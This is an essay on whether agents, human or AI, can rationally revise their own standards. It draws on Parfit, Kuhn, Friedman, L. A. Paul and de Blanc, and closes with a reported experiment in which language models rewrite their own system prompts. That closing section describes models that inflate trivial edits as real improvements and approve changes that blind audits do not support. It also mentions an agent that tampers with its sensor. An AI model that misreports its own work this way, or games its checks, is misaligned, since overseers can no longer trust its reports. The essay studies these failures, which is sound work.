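A long drift can be for the better. A man whose parents taught him that women should not vote might give up this view little by little, through a friendship, a book and the birth of a daughter, until he has opinions that would have disgusted him at twenty. Most of us would say the twenty-year-old was wrong. An earlier self's disapproval shows that the standards have changed a great deal, but not whether they have improved.

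The philosopher David Copp complained in 1985 that reflective equilibrium offers only a drifting standard of justification, because people can change their minds when none of the relevant facts have changed. But an agent that has learned something can usually point to a fact or an argument that the earlier version did not have. The assistant could keep a copy of version 1 and show it the material that persuaded the later versions. Suppose version 11 has dropped the 200-word limit because records showed that half the readers of short answers came back with the same question. If version 1 would also drop the limit after reading the records, it disapproved only because it hadn't seen them. Gandhi, by contrast, could know everything about the man he would be after a hundred pills and be just as horrified.

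If version 1 still objects, the result is harder to interpret, because some lessons may require experience. Carlsmith describes a man who is about to buy a grand piano for $10,000, although he knows that a malaria charity could use the money to save several lives. If he saw what saving those lives meant, he would want to donate. But Carlsmith also describes bliss-inducing machines whose users regularly come to think that time in the machine is the highest good. In both cases, an experience makes someone care about something that a description had not. Most people would trust the first change more than the second, but they would find it hard to explain why without relying on the values they already have.

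Carlsmith discusses a test that is some help here. If a method of persuasion would have worked equally well for any conclusion, that counts against it. A pattern of pixels that could convince people of anything would be a poor reason to believe something. The pills also do badly on this test if the chemist could just as easily have made pills against honesty. The evidence about short answers does better, because different records would have supported a different edit. But the test has exceptions in both directions. People love their home towns and would have loved other towns had they grown up there, but few regard this as brainwashing. A novel might turn its readers into egoists through its particular content, with no false statements or bad logic, and an altruist might still be right to avoid it.

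Agreement between copies that took different routes is also some evidence of learning, but it is weaker evidence if the copies were all under the same pressure. Ten assistants whose users reward flattery may all become flatterers, whatever order their edits came in. Carlsmith raises the possibility of a wrong idea that all his idealised selves would end up accepting, whatever they did to avoid it.

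Perhaps the most useful evidence is the reason for each approval. Gandhi took every pill for the money, not because he had come to think better of killing, so none of his hundred approvals was a judgment in favour of the standards he ended up with. The man with the daughter changed his mind because he thought he had been mistaken. If an assistant records its reasons, people can tell these cases apart. If most of the entries amount to "the user was pleased", the length of the list is not a sign of progress. The record is only as good as the assistant's honesty and self-knowledge, and both may have changed along with the file.

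### Checks against the original, and caps

The most direct safeguard is to require the approval of the original version as well as the current one. This would stop Gandhi at five pills if we ask the original Gandhi whether to take a sixth after five. He says no, because the sixth would reduce the value of the series from 2.5 to 2.4. But if we ask him whether six pills would be better than none, he says yes, and he gives the same answer for every number up to nine. An original version that sees only the latest edit may be even more lenient. Raising a limit from 400 words to 420 looks harmless to someone who does not know that it began at 200.

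The check blocks gradual corruption, but it also blocks any learning that the original cannot recognise as learning. The man whose views on women changed would have needed permission from his twenty-year-old self. In a milder version, the original's objection would lead to a review by someone else instead of settling the matter. This follows Elgin's view that initial commitments deserve some presumption in their favour but may give way to good reasons. The check is easier to apply to an assistant than to a person, because the assistant's first file can be reread at any time. But if developers have since replaced the language model that reads the file, the old text may no longer produce the old judgments.

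A cap on total distance is easier to apply, because no one has to consult the original. The assistant might have to keep at least six of its first ten standards, for example. This guarantees some direct overlap with version 1, which continuity alone does not. But the cap's usefulness depends on how distance is measured. If every changed line counts equally, the assistant could replace its four most important lines and then be forbidden to correct a spelling mistake in a fifth. If distance is measured by the amount of text changed, adding the word "not" to a line would count as a very small edit, even though it can reverse the line's meaning.

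The size of the cap is also somewhat arbitrary, as Alexander admits about his own solution, the Schelling fence. Named after the economist Thomas Schelling, this is a dividing line that gets its force from people's expectation that they will hold to it. Alexander's other example is a man who plays a computer game late into the night and always thinks ten more minutes would be worth it. He is more likely to stop at midnight than at 12:10, because no time after midnight stands out. People can sometimes move such a line without losing it. Alexander notes that parts of Europe have banned Holocaust denial for years and that people there seem content with this, perhaps because tradition now protects this exception to free speech.

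Gandhi needs his friend because he expects his later selves to want a different limit. The assistant has the same problem if it can edit the cap like any other line in its file. A version that has already replaced four standards could raise the cap to five, and the next version could raise it to six.

### A fixed core and the power to go back

The assistant could avoid this by making some lines unchangeable, including the cap. This fixed core would protect what matters most and leave the assistant free to experiment with the rest. But it must be enforced from outside the file, because anyone who can edit the file can delete a line marked permanent. Any mistake in the core also becomes permanent. And a fixed line can change in effect if it depends on lines that can be edited. For example, if line 1 is fixed but the definition of "source" in another line is not, the assistant could gradually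 come to count rumours as sources without touching line 1.

In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) describes someone who tries to keep part of his own character from changing. A young nineteenth-century Russian expects to inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He then asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think of him as having ceased to exist.

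Years later he does lose them, and he asks her to revoke the document. People can normally release others from promises made to them. Parfit suggests that she may feel unable to accept the release, because she made the promise to the young man she married, and the cynical man who now asks is at most his later self. She can feel this way without thinking that her husband has become incapable of sound judgment.

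Her loyalty makes sense if his ideals faded. But suppose he has discovered that the land carries debts that would ruin the peasants who received it. The young man would have wanted to know this, and keeping the promise as he worded it would defeat his purpose. He could have asked her to refuse if he had stopped caring about the peasants, and to agree if he had learned that the gift would hurt them. That wording protects his ideals and lets him correct his plan. It also gives his wife more power than the simple promise does, because she must decide which has happened, and she may make mistakes or her own ideals may change.

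The Russian deliberately made it hard to go back. An agent may instead want to keep every earlier version of itself so that it can undo any edit. This makes people more willing to try promising changes, and it lets them correct mistakes that nobody could foresee. But it does not prevent anything by itself, because the agent may no longer want to go back. After a hundred pills, Gandhi could have the antidote in his pocket and no wish to take it. The latest version of an agent is usually the one least likely to see what is wrong with its latest edits, so the power to restore earlier versions is most useful when somebody else holds it. That person can misuse the power, and can reverse what the agent has learned as easily as they can reverse corruption.

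Edits also get harder to undo with time. If the assistant has written five later lines that depend on a relaxed word limit, restoring the old limit may make the file incoherent. Restoring the file also doesn't help users who have already acted on bad answers.

Carlsmith imagines sending copies of himself to explore risky ideas while other copies supervise them, so that he can learn from the results before he changes. One reader suggested that the explorers work in a locked room, and that the supervisor read their conclusions only if every explorer passes a lie-detector test while denying having come across a dangerous idea. Supervised exploration catches some errors before he adopts them, when they are easiest to undo. But Carlsmith found that he could always imagine another layer of supervisors to check the first, and saw no natural place to stop.

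A more modest arrangement is to let every edit lapse after three months unless someone who has seen the original file renews it. A bad edit can then lapse even if the people in charge never notice the problem, but useful edits will also lapse if nobody renews them.

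## Replacing a whole set of standards at once

Caps and expiry dates suit an agent that changes a little at a time. But some changes are larger. Physicists have replaced one theory of space and time with another, people lose their faith or find one, and a user can replace all five lines of the assistant's file. Neurath's crew can never replace every beam of their ship at once. If Neurath was right that standards are like this too, more of the old ones must survive such changes than it seems.

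A replacement can easily satisfy the old standards if line 5 is permissive enough. It is less easy to show that those standards also contain a good reason for adopting five particular new lines.

### Kuhn, Carnap and the choice of a framework

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the American historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists usually work within a paradigm, a shared body of theory, methods and model solutions that they use to judge whether an answer is correct. During a revolution the two sides no longer share a paradigm, so neither can prove its case by rules that the other accepts. Kuhn compared switching paradigms to a religious conversion.

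Carnap had described a similar situation more calmly. The philosopher of science Michael Friedman (2002) compares the two views in *Kant, Kuhn, And The Rationality Of Science*. For Carnap, people can call a statement correct only by the rules of a linguistic framework. They answer internal questions by the rules of a framework they have already adopted. An external question, about which framework to adopt, has no correct answer, and people can only ask which framework suits their purposes. A mathematician who most wants to avoid contradictions may choose intuitionistic logic, which does not assume that every statement is either true or false, while a physicist who wants convenient calculations may choose classical logic.

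Quine objected that nobody can draw a sharp line between the rules of a language and claims about the world, and Friedman notes that most philosophers now accept this. For an agent choosing its standards, a more immediate problem with Carnap's view is that the choice depends on a purpose, which is also a standard. The mathematician and the physicist choose differently because they have different purposes. Carnap's advice works for people who know what they want from a logic, but it is little help to an assistant deciding whether to aim at accuracy or popularity.

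Kuhn denied that scientific revolutions were irrational. Late in his career he argued that accuracy, scope, simplicity and a few similar criteria continue to apply through every revolution, because a scientist who preferred a theory that did worse on them would defeat his own purpose. On this account a revolution replaces a great deal but keeps the most important standards.

Friedman thinks Kuhn's reply misses the real difficulty. It shows that science has become a better instrument for prediction, which hardly anyone doubts, but not that the two sides in a revolution could have reasoned with each other at the time. Friedman calls this ability communicative rationality, a term he takes from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. An agent deciding alone may care less about this ability, but Kuhn's reply also depends on an aim that all scientists share. Two instruction files with different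 aims may have no such list of criteria in common.

### From Newton to Einstein

Friedman answered Kuhn at length in *Dynamics of Reason* (2001). According to ILLC's *Extending the Dynamics of Reason* (2012), a notice for a lecture he gave in Amsterdam, the book defends the move from Newton's physics to Einstein's as rational, despite the historical divide between them.

Friedman begins by disagreeing with Quine about how the parts of a theory are related. Under Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, and acceleration is a rate of change at an instant, so nobody could state the law without the calculus. Under the law of gravitation, bodies accelerate toward each other, but this means nothing without a frame of reference, which the laws of motion define. Friedman calls such principles constitutive, because they make it possible to state and test the rest of the theory. They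 need not be well entrenched. The calculus, for example, was so controversial that Newton disguised his use of it.

Einstein replaced constitutive principles, including the principle that physical space is Euclidean. Friedman therefore has to explain how a physicist could have had reasons to follow Einstein.

Part of his explanation looks back from the new theory to the old one. Suppose a spacecraft moves away from Earth at speed u and fires a probe forward at speed v relative to itself. Newton's physics gives the probe a speed of u + v relative to Earth. Einstein's special theory of relativity gives

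w = (u + v) / (1 + uv/c²),

where c is the speed of light.

| u and v | Newton | Einstein |
|---|---|---|
| 30 metres per second each | 60 metres per second | Less by under a trillionth of a metre per second |
| 10% of the speed of light each | 20% | 19.8% |
| 50% of the speed of light each | 100% | 80% |

As c grows without limit, uv/c² approaches zero and Newton's rule remains. The curved geometry of general relativity likewise becomes flat in very small regions. The old theory remains as a limiting case, and the new one explains why it worked so well for so long.

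Kuhn denied that recovering Newton's laws as a limiting case of relativity amounts to deriving them, because words such as "mass" have a different meaning in relativity. Friedman accepts that the limiting case only lets later physicists make sense of Newton, and it could not have persuaded anyone in 1900 to accept relativity.

He therefore also looks for reasons that were available beforehand. His main example is Einstein's argument about a rotating disk, given below with convenient numbers.

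1. According to special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905, a moving rod is shorter in its direction of motion.
2. Imagine a disk that spins so fast that its rim moves at 60% of the speed of light. For an observer standing beside it, rods laid along the rim shrink to 80% of their length. Rods laid along a diameter keep theirs, because they move sideways.
3. More rods therefore fit around the rim. Counted in rods, the circumference divided by the diameter is π/0.8, or about 3.93, whereas in Euclid's geometry it is always π.
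4. Somebody riding on the disk feels a push outward. Einstein's principle of equivalence allows her to treat this push as gravity, which suggests that gravity and non-Euclidean geometry go together.

The third step assumes, as the German physicist Hermann von Helmholtz had, that measuring rods reveal the geometry of space. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré thought people could always keep Euclid's geometry as a convention, for instance by saying that the rods had changed length. Einstein had used Poincaré's idea in his earlier work and now followed Helmholtz. A physicist with a nineteenth-century education could know both positions and follow the whole argument. Friedman thinks philosophical debates of this sort connect the two sides, because both can take part in them while the physics is in dispute.

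A follower of Poincaré could understand every step of the philosophical argument for the new framework and still keep Euclidean geometry. Friedman accepts this, since he thinks philosophy makes a new framework worth serious consideration without proving it right. Most of the remaining support came from predictions, such as the one about Mercury's orbit, and so depended on the criteria that Kuhn thought permanent. People could use the old framework to reach the new one because they kept some of it during the change.

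### Criticising foundations from inside

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can have reasons against her most basic standards. Ben-Menahem's *Changing one's mind* (2020) finds the same argument in the work of Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Menachem Fisch. Both compare basic standards to the axioms of a deductive system. People cannot prove or disprove axioms within the system, and likewise cannot criticise basic standards using standards derived from them. Fisch concludes that the first prompt must come from outside, and that people can assess their framework only after this prompt has made them ambivalent about it.

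Ben-Menahem agrees that outsiders often help but denies that they are necessary. Newton knew that his physics used two concepts of mass, one for how strongly a body resists acceleration and one for how strongly gravity pulls it. He could find no reason why the two were always equal. This puzzle within Newton's theory remained for more than two centuries until Einstein took it seriously.

She also rejects the comparison with axioms, because people's beliefs and norms are not ordered so neatly. People give up an ideology when they see where it has led, and seldom because they have examined its foundations. She imagines a man who eats meat without a second thought until he learns how raising cattle harms the environment. He stops eating meat and later leaves his religion because it requires animal sacrifice, and neither step looks irrational.

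This is persuasive, and it applies even to axioms, since a terrible theorem is a reason to doubt the axioms behind it. But it works only if the man already cares about the environment. Ben-Menahem grants that calling a result disagreeable is a normative judgment, but she thinks people can make it from within their existing standards. On her account, radical change can be rational because it is less total than it looks.

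### Choices that change the chooser

A big decision in personal life may change the standards a person would use to make it. Ullmann-Margalit (2006), in *Big Decisions*, distinguishes three ways this can happen. Someone who opts knows that the choice will transform her and that she can't take it back, and the life she turned down continues to matter to her. A convert changes just as much but typically feels that the truth has left no real alternative. Ullmann-Margalit's examples include conversions to and from communism. Someone who drifts takes a series of ordinary steps and only later sees that they added up to a big decision.

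She heard about a man who hesitated to have children because all his friends had become boring when they had theirs. He finally had a child, became boring, and was happy. Before the birth he did not want the preferences he would later have, but afterward he approved of them. She asks who is entitled to say whether he chose correctly.

The American philosopher Ruth Chang, in *Transformative Choices*, thinks that cases like this, in which a later event transforms the chooser, pose no difficulty for standard theories of rational choice. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has proposed a way to handle them, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes. He combines the values of a person's present and future selves, giving each a weight. Suppose the man now rates a childless life at 8 out of 10 and fatherhood at 3, but would rate fatherhood at 9 once he was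 a father. Let w be the weight of his present self. Staying childless is worth 8, since his values would not change. Having a child is worth

3w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 6w,

so he should have one only if w is less than 1/6.

At w = 1 the man judges the future by his present values, like the realistic agent of Everitt and colleagues. At w = 0 he resembles their hedonistic agent and should take any drug that would leave him delighted with his life. The calculation shows how much depends on w, but the man still has to choose w, and his two selves would choose differently. The calculation also assumes that the 3 and the 9 are on the same scale. The American philosopher L. A. Paul objects that the method treats a person's future self as if it were another person.

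Paul's own argument begins with a different problem, that of choosing an experience without knowing what it will be like. She calls an experience transformative if it both changes a person's core preferences and teaches her what the experience is like, which she could not have learned without having it. Her main example is having a first child. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, Paul argues that people who choose to have a child, or to stay childless, by imagining what parenthood would be like are not choosing rationally, because they cannot know.

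Critics reply that people can know enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some point out that a woman who has raised a much younger brother has useful evidence, and that anyone can find out about lost sleep. Others imagine a mystery box that gives everyone who looks into it a good experience they cannot describe, and it seems reasonable to look. Paul answers that someone who relies on such reports is not choosing by what the experience would be like for her, and that such a personal choice should rest on her own values.

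An agent that only wants a good reason can ignore this answer and use the reports. It should still be careful with them, since people who use Carlsmith's bliss machines also approve of the machines. Parents can at least report on things that childless people also care about, such as their health and friendships.

Paul suggests that people choose a transformative experience to discover who they will become. They have that preference beforehand, so they can justify the choice by their old standards. But the preference doesn't help someone choose between two transformations, since she would discover something either way. It also seems a poor reason to have a child.

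Ullmann-Margalit gives more practical advice. She thinks people who can't make a big decision rationally can still make it reasonably, by taking smaller steps that disrupt their present life less and can be reversed. A couple might live together before they marry. This is good advice when the early steps provide information about the later ones. But the couple may then marry because moving out has become awkward, which is close to drifting. They avoid this only if they remember that they are still deciding whether to marry and are willing to stop. Parenthood allows few such steps, because people can't have a child on a trial basis.

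### Aspiring to a value one only partly grasps

Agnes Callard, an American philosopher, denies that people usually leap into new values. *Proleptic Reasons* (2016) describes someone who sets out to appreciate classical music but at first hears little in it. He doesn't yet grasp the music's value, so he can't give that as his reason for studying it, and he isn't studying it just to get a good grade. He knows that his appreciation is defective and wants to improve it. Callard calls this kind of reason proleptic, or anticipatory. She holds that a person can act rationally even if her idea of the good she is pursuing "is not quite on target" (quoted in Thomason, *Aspiration*).

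Callard applies this to parenthood as well. A couple decide to have a child in the middle of a long process, when they have already thought about children, watched other parents and begun to see themselves differently. Much of the change in their values comes before the decision, and more comes after it, though the decision may look sudden to their friends.

A reviewer complains in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality* that Callard's aspirants don't seem to want to do what they are learning to do. They respect music intellectually but take no pleasure in it, whereas most people who come to love music began by enjoying some of it. The reviewer is right about most music lovers, and this makes aspiration easier to defend, because a student who already enjoys a few pieces has some reason, by his present standards, to look for more.

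A more serious worry is that there may be nothing for the aspirant to grasp. A recruit to a cult is also told that his understanding is defective and will improve with practice. The music student can partly protect himself by asking whether the music gives him anything he can recognise along the way, and whether people who studied it and gave it up have sensible objections to it. Like Friedman's physicist, he needs some part of the new outlook to make sense in terms of the old one.

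### Carrying a goal into a new model of the world

An agent's standards may also no longer apply after it learns something new. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considers an agent with a utility function defined over the states of its ontology, its model of what the world contains. Suppose its designers tell it to keep a room at a certain temperature and define temperature by the movement of atoms. If it then adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms, so the goal would no longer determine which states are good. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

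The designers could avoid the crisis by defining the agent's goal in terms of its sensor readings, which remain available under any model. But they wanted a warm room, and an agent with that goal might tamper with the thermometer instead.

De Blanc's solution is to translate. Let O₀ be the old model, O₁ the new one, and U the utility function on O₀. He looks for a mapping φ that takes each state of O₁ to a state of O₀, or to several with different probabilities. The agent then values a new state s by

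U₁(s) = the sum, over old states o, of φ(o given s) × U(o).

To find φ, a program also looks for a mapping in the other direction and adjusts both mappings until each model can be used in place of the other. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts the result of an action there, and translates that result back, it should get something close to the new model's prediction. The two models should also predict similar sensor readings.

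His example is a corridor. The agent believes that it has four cells, can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that there are five cells. The best mapping from ten runs of the program was roughly this:

| New cell | Corresponding old cell | Value if the goal was old cell 4 | Value if the goal was old cell 3 |
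|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The third column is de Blanc's case, and the agent goes to the right end, as almost anyone would expect. The last column applies his mapping to a different goal, old cell 3, which was both the third from the left and the second from the right. In the longer corridor these are different cells, and the mapping sends the agent to the second from the right. The designer may have meant the third from the left, or may never have thought about which one.

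De Blanc presents the method as a first attempt and calls it ad hoc. It works only for small models that have a finite number of states and share the same sensors and actions. It also gives two new states the same value if they correspond to the same old state, and more computing power would not fix this. Suppose the assistant used to treat every web page as a source and now learns that some pages were made up by other language models. If both kinds of page correspond to "source" in its old model, line 1 will permit it to rely on either. The old goal doesn't distinguish between them, so somebody has to decide whether the difference matters.

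### The basic structure of a constitution

Judges face a similar task when they decide whether an amended constitution is still the one they are supposed to uphold. In *Kesavananda Bharati v. State of Kerala* (1973), the head of a Hindu monastery challenged land reforms that affected its property. The Supreme Court of India held, by seven judges to six, that Parliament could amend any part of the constitution but could not destroy its basic structure. Several judges listed parts of this structure, such as democracy, secularism and the separation of powers. One argument was that the power to amend a constitution presupposes that the constitution survives the amendment.

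Under this test, an amendment's validity depends on its content. In 1976 Parliament passed a long amendment that altered dozens of provisions. In Minerva Mills (1980), the court struck down two parts of it, including a short clause declaring that Parliament's power to amend had no limit. The judges reasoned that a body with limited power could not use that power to make itself unlimited. An amendment of 1987, by contrast, provided for an official Hindi text with the same meaning as the original. Practically every word of that text could be different, but the amendment posed no threat to the basic structure.

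Critics rightly object that the constitution never mentions a basic structure, that the judges' lists differ, and that unelected judges can now overrule Parliament on a matter that has no agreed definition. The doctrine also protects whatever the judges find basic, which in a worse constitution might include a monarch's powers or a racial hierarchy. But any test of content requires someone to interpret that content, and a rule based on word count would have allowed the short clause and blocked the translation.

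A basic standard may not be stated in any single provision. In the assistant's file, the rule that accuracy matters more than obedience follows from line 4 and from the placement of line 1 before line 3, although no line states it. If a user moved line 3 to the top, the wording of the file would not change, but the assistant would have to make unsupported claims whenever a user preferred them.

### Size, speed, approval, intelligibility and reversibility

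People who call wholesale replacement dangerous may have any of several properties in mind. The change may be large, either in its wording or in the values it affects. It may be fast or irreversible. It may be unacceptable by the old standards. It may also be unintelligible to an agent who holds them, meaning that the agent can't understand what the new standards require or why anyone would want that.

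The following rewording changes every line of the file at once.

| Present line | New wording |
|---|---|
| State only what a source supports. | Make no claim that your references fail to back up. |
| Keep answers under 200 words. | No reply may run to 200 words or more. |
| Follow the user's stated preferences. | Do as the person asking has said they would like. |
| Where lines conflict, the earlier prevails. | If two rules clash, obey whichever comes first. |
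| Change a line only if the change serves the other lines better. | Leave each rule as it is unless an edit would help the rest do their work. |

The two versions have hardly a phrase in common, but they contain the same requirements in the same order of priority. Deleting only one word from the original 34-word file, the "only" in line 1, does change the requirements. The line becomes "State what a source supports," and the assistant may then add guesses of its own, because no line forbids them.

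A word count would rank these two edits in the wrong order. It is better to give both versions of a file the same cases, including some in which lines conflict, and compare the answers. The rewording should be tested this way too, because a language model may respond differently to two instructions that mean the same thing to a human reader.

| Change | Size | Speed | Approved by the old standards? | Intelligible to them? | Reversible? |
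|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newton to Einstein | Large | About ten years | In part | Mostly | Yes |
| Having a first child | Large | Months or years | Disputed | In part | No |
| Coming to love classical music | Moderate | Years | They approve the attempt | In part | Mostly |
| Finding a fifth cell in the corridor | Small | At once | Yes, given the mapping | Yes | Nearly |
| Rewording all five lines | All the text, no values | At once | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a copy |
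| Deleting "only" | One word, one value | At once | No | Yes | Yes, if somebody notices |

The claim that wholesale rewriting breaks continuity of values, while small edits preserve it, conflates several of these columns. If "wholesale" refers to the text, the rewording is a counterexample. If it refers to the values, the claim is true by definition, since versions that share few values are not continuous. Deleting "only" preserves continuity in the defined sense, because the other four lines keep their meaning, but that continuity does not help a user who wanted accurate answers.

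Approval and intelligibility can also each occur without the other. Gandhi understood what a murderer was, which is why he rejected the idea of becoming one. An assistant with a trusting fifth line could approve a file in a language it can't read. Intelligibility seems the better protection against a bad wholesale change, because an agent that understands the new standards can at least object to them. DePaul's convert, whose outlook was changed by a book, is in a stronger position if she can still explain to her former self what persuaded her.

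Sudden change is sometimes safer than gradual change. In 1967 Sweden switched overnight from driving on the left to driving on the right. The change to the rule was small, but making it gradually, with lorries switching first and cars a month later, would have killed people. Newton likewise introduced his calculus, his laws of motion and his law of gravitation together, because each depended on the one before.

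Whether a change can be reversed depends on what else it affects. Koch points out that changing the mechanism that revises rules can damage a system's ability to detect or correct later mistakes. A user who replaces lines 1 to 4 makes a bigger change than one who replaces only line 5, but keeping line 5 preserves the assistant's old way of noticing that something has gone wrong. If the new line 5 is bad, the assistant may never look at its copy of the old file.

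Even when a wholesale change is intelligible, approved and reversible, it makes the source of any problem harder to find. If the assistant replaces one line and its answers get worse, the new line is probably the cause. If it replaces all five, the fault may lie in any of them or in some combination, which makes 31 possibilities. This is Duhem's problem again, and it is harder here because the assistant has kept no old lines to hold fixed during the test. The assistant can narrow down the cause by restoring the old lines one at a time on a copy. A person who has changed her religion, her job and her country in the same year can't run that test, and may never find out which change made her happier.

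## Experiments in which language models rewrite their own instructions

The assistant with the five-line file is imaginary, but researchers have begun to let real language models edit similar files. Their experiments show what models do when allowed to edit their instructions, and how far one version's approval of the next can be trusted, but they don't settle whether any revision was justified.

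### Fifty-four runs from an empty prompt

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a language model reads before a conversation begins. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models write and rewrite their own system prompts: Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Anthropic, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 from OpenAI, Grok-4 from xAI, and Gemini-3 Pro from Google. Each model started with an empty prompt and went through the following loop.

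1. The model reads its current prompt and a message from the version before it.
2. It drafts a new prompt.
3. It holds test conversations with a copy of itself that runs on the draft.
4. It commits the draft, drops it and tries again, or declares that no further change would help.

A committed draft becomes the prompt of the next version. If a model had not stopped after 20 versions, Stroganov normally ended the run.

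He tried three sets of instructions. In freedom mode, he set no goal and told the model it could choose to do nothing. In happiness mode, he asked for a happier version of the model, and in improvement mode for a better one, leaving the model to decide what "happier" or "better" meant. Each model did three runs in each mode, for a total of 54 runs and 3,727 test conversations. The loop had no revision rule like line 5 of the assistant's file, so the models had to work out for themselves what counted as a good reason to change a prompt.

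| Model | Runs in which it stopped, out of 9 | Average final version | Test conversations per version | Drafts it did not commit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 2.8 | 14.1 | 71.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 3.0 | 18.4 | 68.2% |
| Grok-4 | 6 | 12.6 | 5.0 | 18.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 | 13.7 | 2.7 | 15.8% |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 | 17.7 | 5.3 | 43.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 18.0 | 2.8 | 3.6% |

Both Claude models stopped in every run, while GPT-4o stopped in only 11%. The instructions also mattered, though less than the model. Models stopped in 15 of the 18 freedom runs, 9 of the happiness runs and 7 of the improvement runs. Grok-4 stopped every time in the freedom and happiness modes but never in improvement mode, where its runs ended only because they had grown too long for the system to process.

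The rejection rates are weak evidence that the Claude models stopped because they rejected more of their own drafts. In several runs, Opus did produce text questioning whether it was improving things "or rearranging deck chairs". But Gemini dropped 44% of its drafts and seldom stopped, while Grok dropped only 18% and stopped in most of its runs. A high rejection rate is also partly a result of stopping early, because a model that ends a run by dropping its last few drafts adds to the count of drafts but not to the count of commits.

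### Models that never finish

Stroganov let one of GPT-4o's improvement runs continue past the limit of 20 versions to see whether the revisions would stop on their own, but they were still going at version 101. The prompt stayed between 200 and 300 words for most of the run, but about 30% of its distinct words were new each time. Version 50 kept all eight sections of version 49 and changed some of the labels, so "Enhanced" became "Unbounded" and "Innovative" became "Pioneering". GPT-4o's note described this as a significant improvement in empathy, cultural insight and ethical innovation.

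Grok's edits were even smaller. One only added the phrase "health literacy" to a list, and Grok called it "a genuine step forward". Minimal change is a policy for removing conflicts, and neither model had found one, so these edits don't illustrate that policy even though they are about as small as edits can be.

Gemini returned to ideas it had already replaced. In one happiness run, it wrote a prompt for a character called the Weaver, who joined threads together. The next version replaced the Weaver with the Gardener, because a finished tapestry does not grow. Gemini then replaced the Gardener with a character who resonated with the world, because a gardener has the burden of managing things. It had returned to the Weaver by version 19 and to the Gardener by version 20. This is close to a real example of the cycle Lewis imagined, in which each of three methods ranks the next one highest.

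### Values that stayed while the words changed

Stroganov also checked whether the models' values survived the editing. He had a language model split the first and last prompts of each run into separate statements and label the value in each. Clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared in at least five of the nine runs of every model, counting GPT-4o's references to accuracy and transparency as honesty. These values were usually in the first version, and GPT-4o still expressed them after a hundred rewrites. No model gave itself a goal of deceiving people or gaining power.

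The wording was much less stable. Stroganov searched every version for words connected with honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty. In 22 of the 54 runs, at least one of these four groups of words disappeared from one version to the next. Some models constantly replaced their terms, while the Claude models tended to cut theirs. In one happiness run, Sonnet cut a 269-word prompt to eight words: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." The new prompt no longer mentioned helpfulness or uncertainty.

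Three values survived even when most of the text did not. This looks like good evidence of continuity of values, but the prompts may not be what preserved them. Stroganov also asked the models about their values with no prompt and no rewriting loop. Google no longer offered the Gemini model by then, but each of the other five had written prompts that resembled its own plain answers slightly more than other models' answers. This suggests that the models were writing down values they already had from training.

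If so, GPT-4o could have deleted every word about honesty in version 30 and restored them in version 31. The values would persist because nobody had retrained the model, and the chain of 101 prompts would contribute little. A harder test would start from a prompt containing a value the model would not add on its own, such as a strong preference for brevity over completeness, and record how many versions that value lasted.

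A model's statements about itself can also change while its value words stay the same. Early in a happiness run, GPT-4o wrote, "As an AI, I don't experience emotions in the human sense." By version 10 it had stopped mentioning that it was an AI, and by the end it wrote of finding deep joy "in the boundless dance of existence". A search for words like "honest" would miss this shift from a cautious statement to a confident one, but a user who cares about honesty would want to know about it.

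### The old prompt as judge

The prompts alone don't show whether the edits improved the models' answers, so Stroganov carried out a blind audit of the improvement runs of five models. He took questions that a model had used to test a new version of its prompt, and had the same model answer each one twice, once under the old prompt and once under the new one. The model, running under the old prompt, then judged the two answers without knowing which was which. It judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and Stroganov counted a verdict only if it was the same both times.

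This is close to a direct test of stepwise approval, because it uses the old standard to judge the new one by its results. Sixteen of the 76 comparisons tested a model's first prompt against an empty one. The model's own prompt won nine of these and lost five, so writing a prompt was only somewhat better than having none. The other 60 compared one self-written prompt with the next.

| Model | New version better | Old version better | No consistent verdict |
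|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| All | 9 | 11 | 40 |

The models had approved every one of these edits when they made them. Judging blind, they preferred the new version's answers in 9 of 60 comparisons and the earlier version's more often. So an agent can formally meet the condition of stepwise approval even when its approvals are almost no guide to the results. Unlike Gandhi, who knew what each pill would do to him, GPT-5.1 did not notice that it was making its answers worse by its own standards.

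Part of the reason is that the models relied on single tests. Stroganov searched 631 of their notes from the improvement runs and found no discussion of whether an apparent improvement might be due to chance. Cai and colleagues build margins of error into their validation rule to prevent this mistake.

GPT-4o judged its own answers in the audit, and its preference flipped with their order in every comparison. Stroganov takes this as a sign that the model's edits to its prompt didn't change its answers. But a judge that always picks the first answer would produce the same result however different the answers were. The audit therefore doesn't show whether the edits had no effect or GPT-4o failed to detect one. Stroganov has published the pairs, so another model could judge them.

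The old prompt may also have contributed little to the verdicts. Stroganov repeated the judging with the same models but without the self-written prompt, and the judges with and without it agreed on 51 of the 60 later edits. Both had instructions to pick the answer that better served the request. The verdicts therefore seem to have come mostly from those instructions and the models' training, and little from the standards the models had written for themselves.

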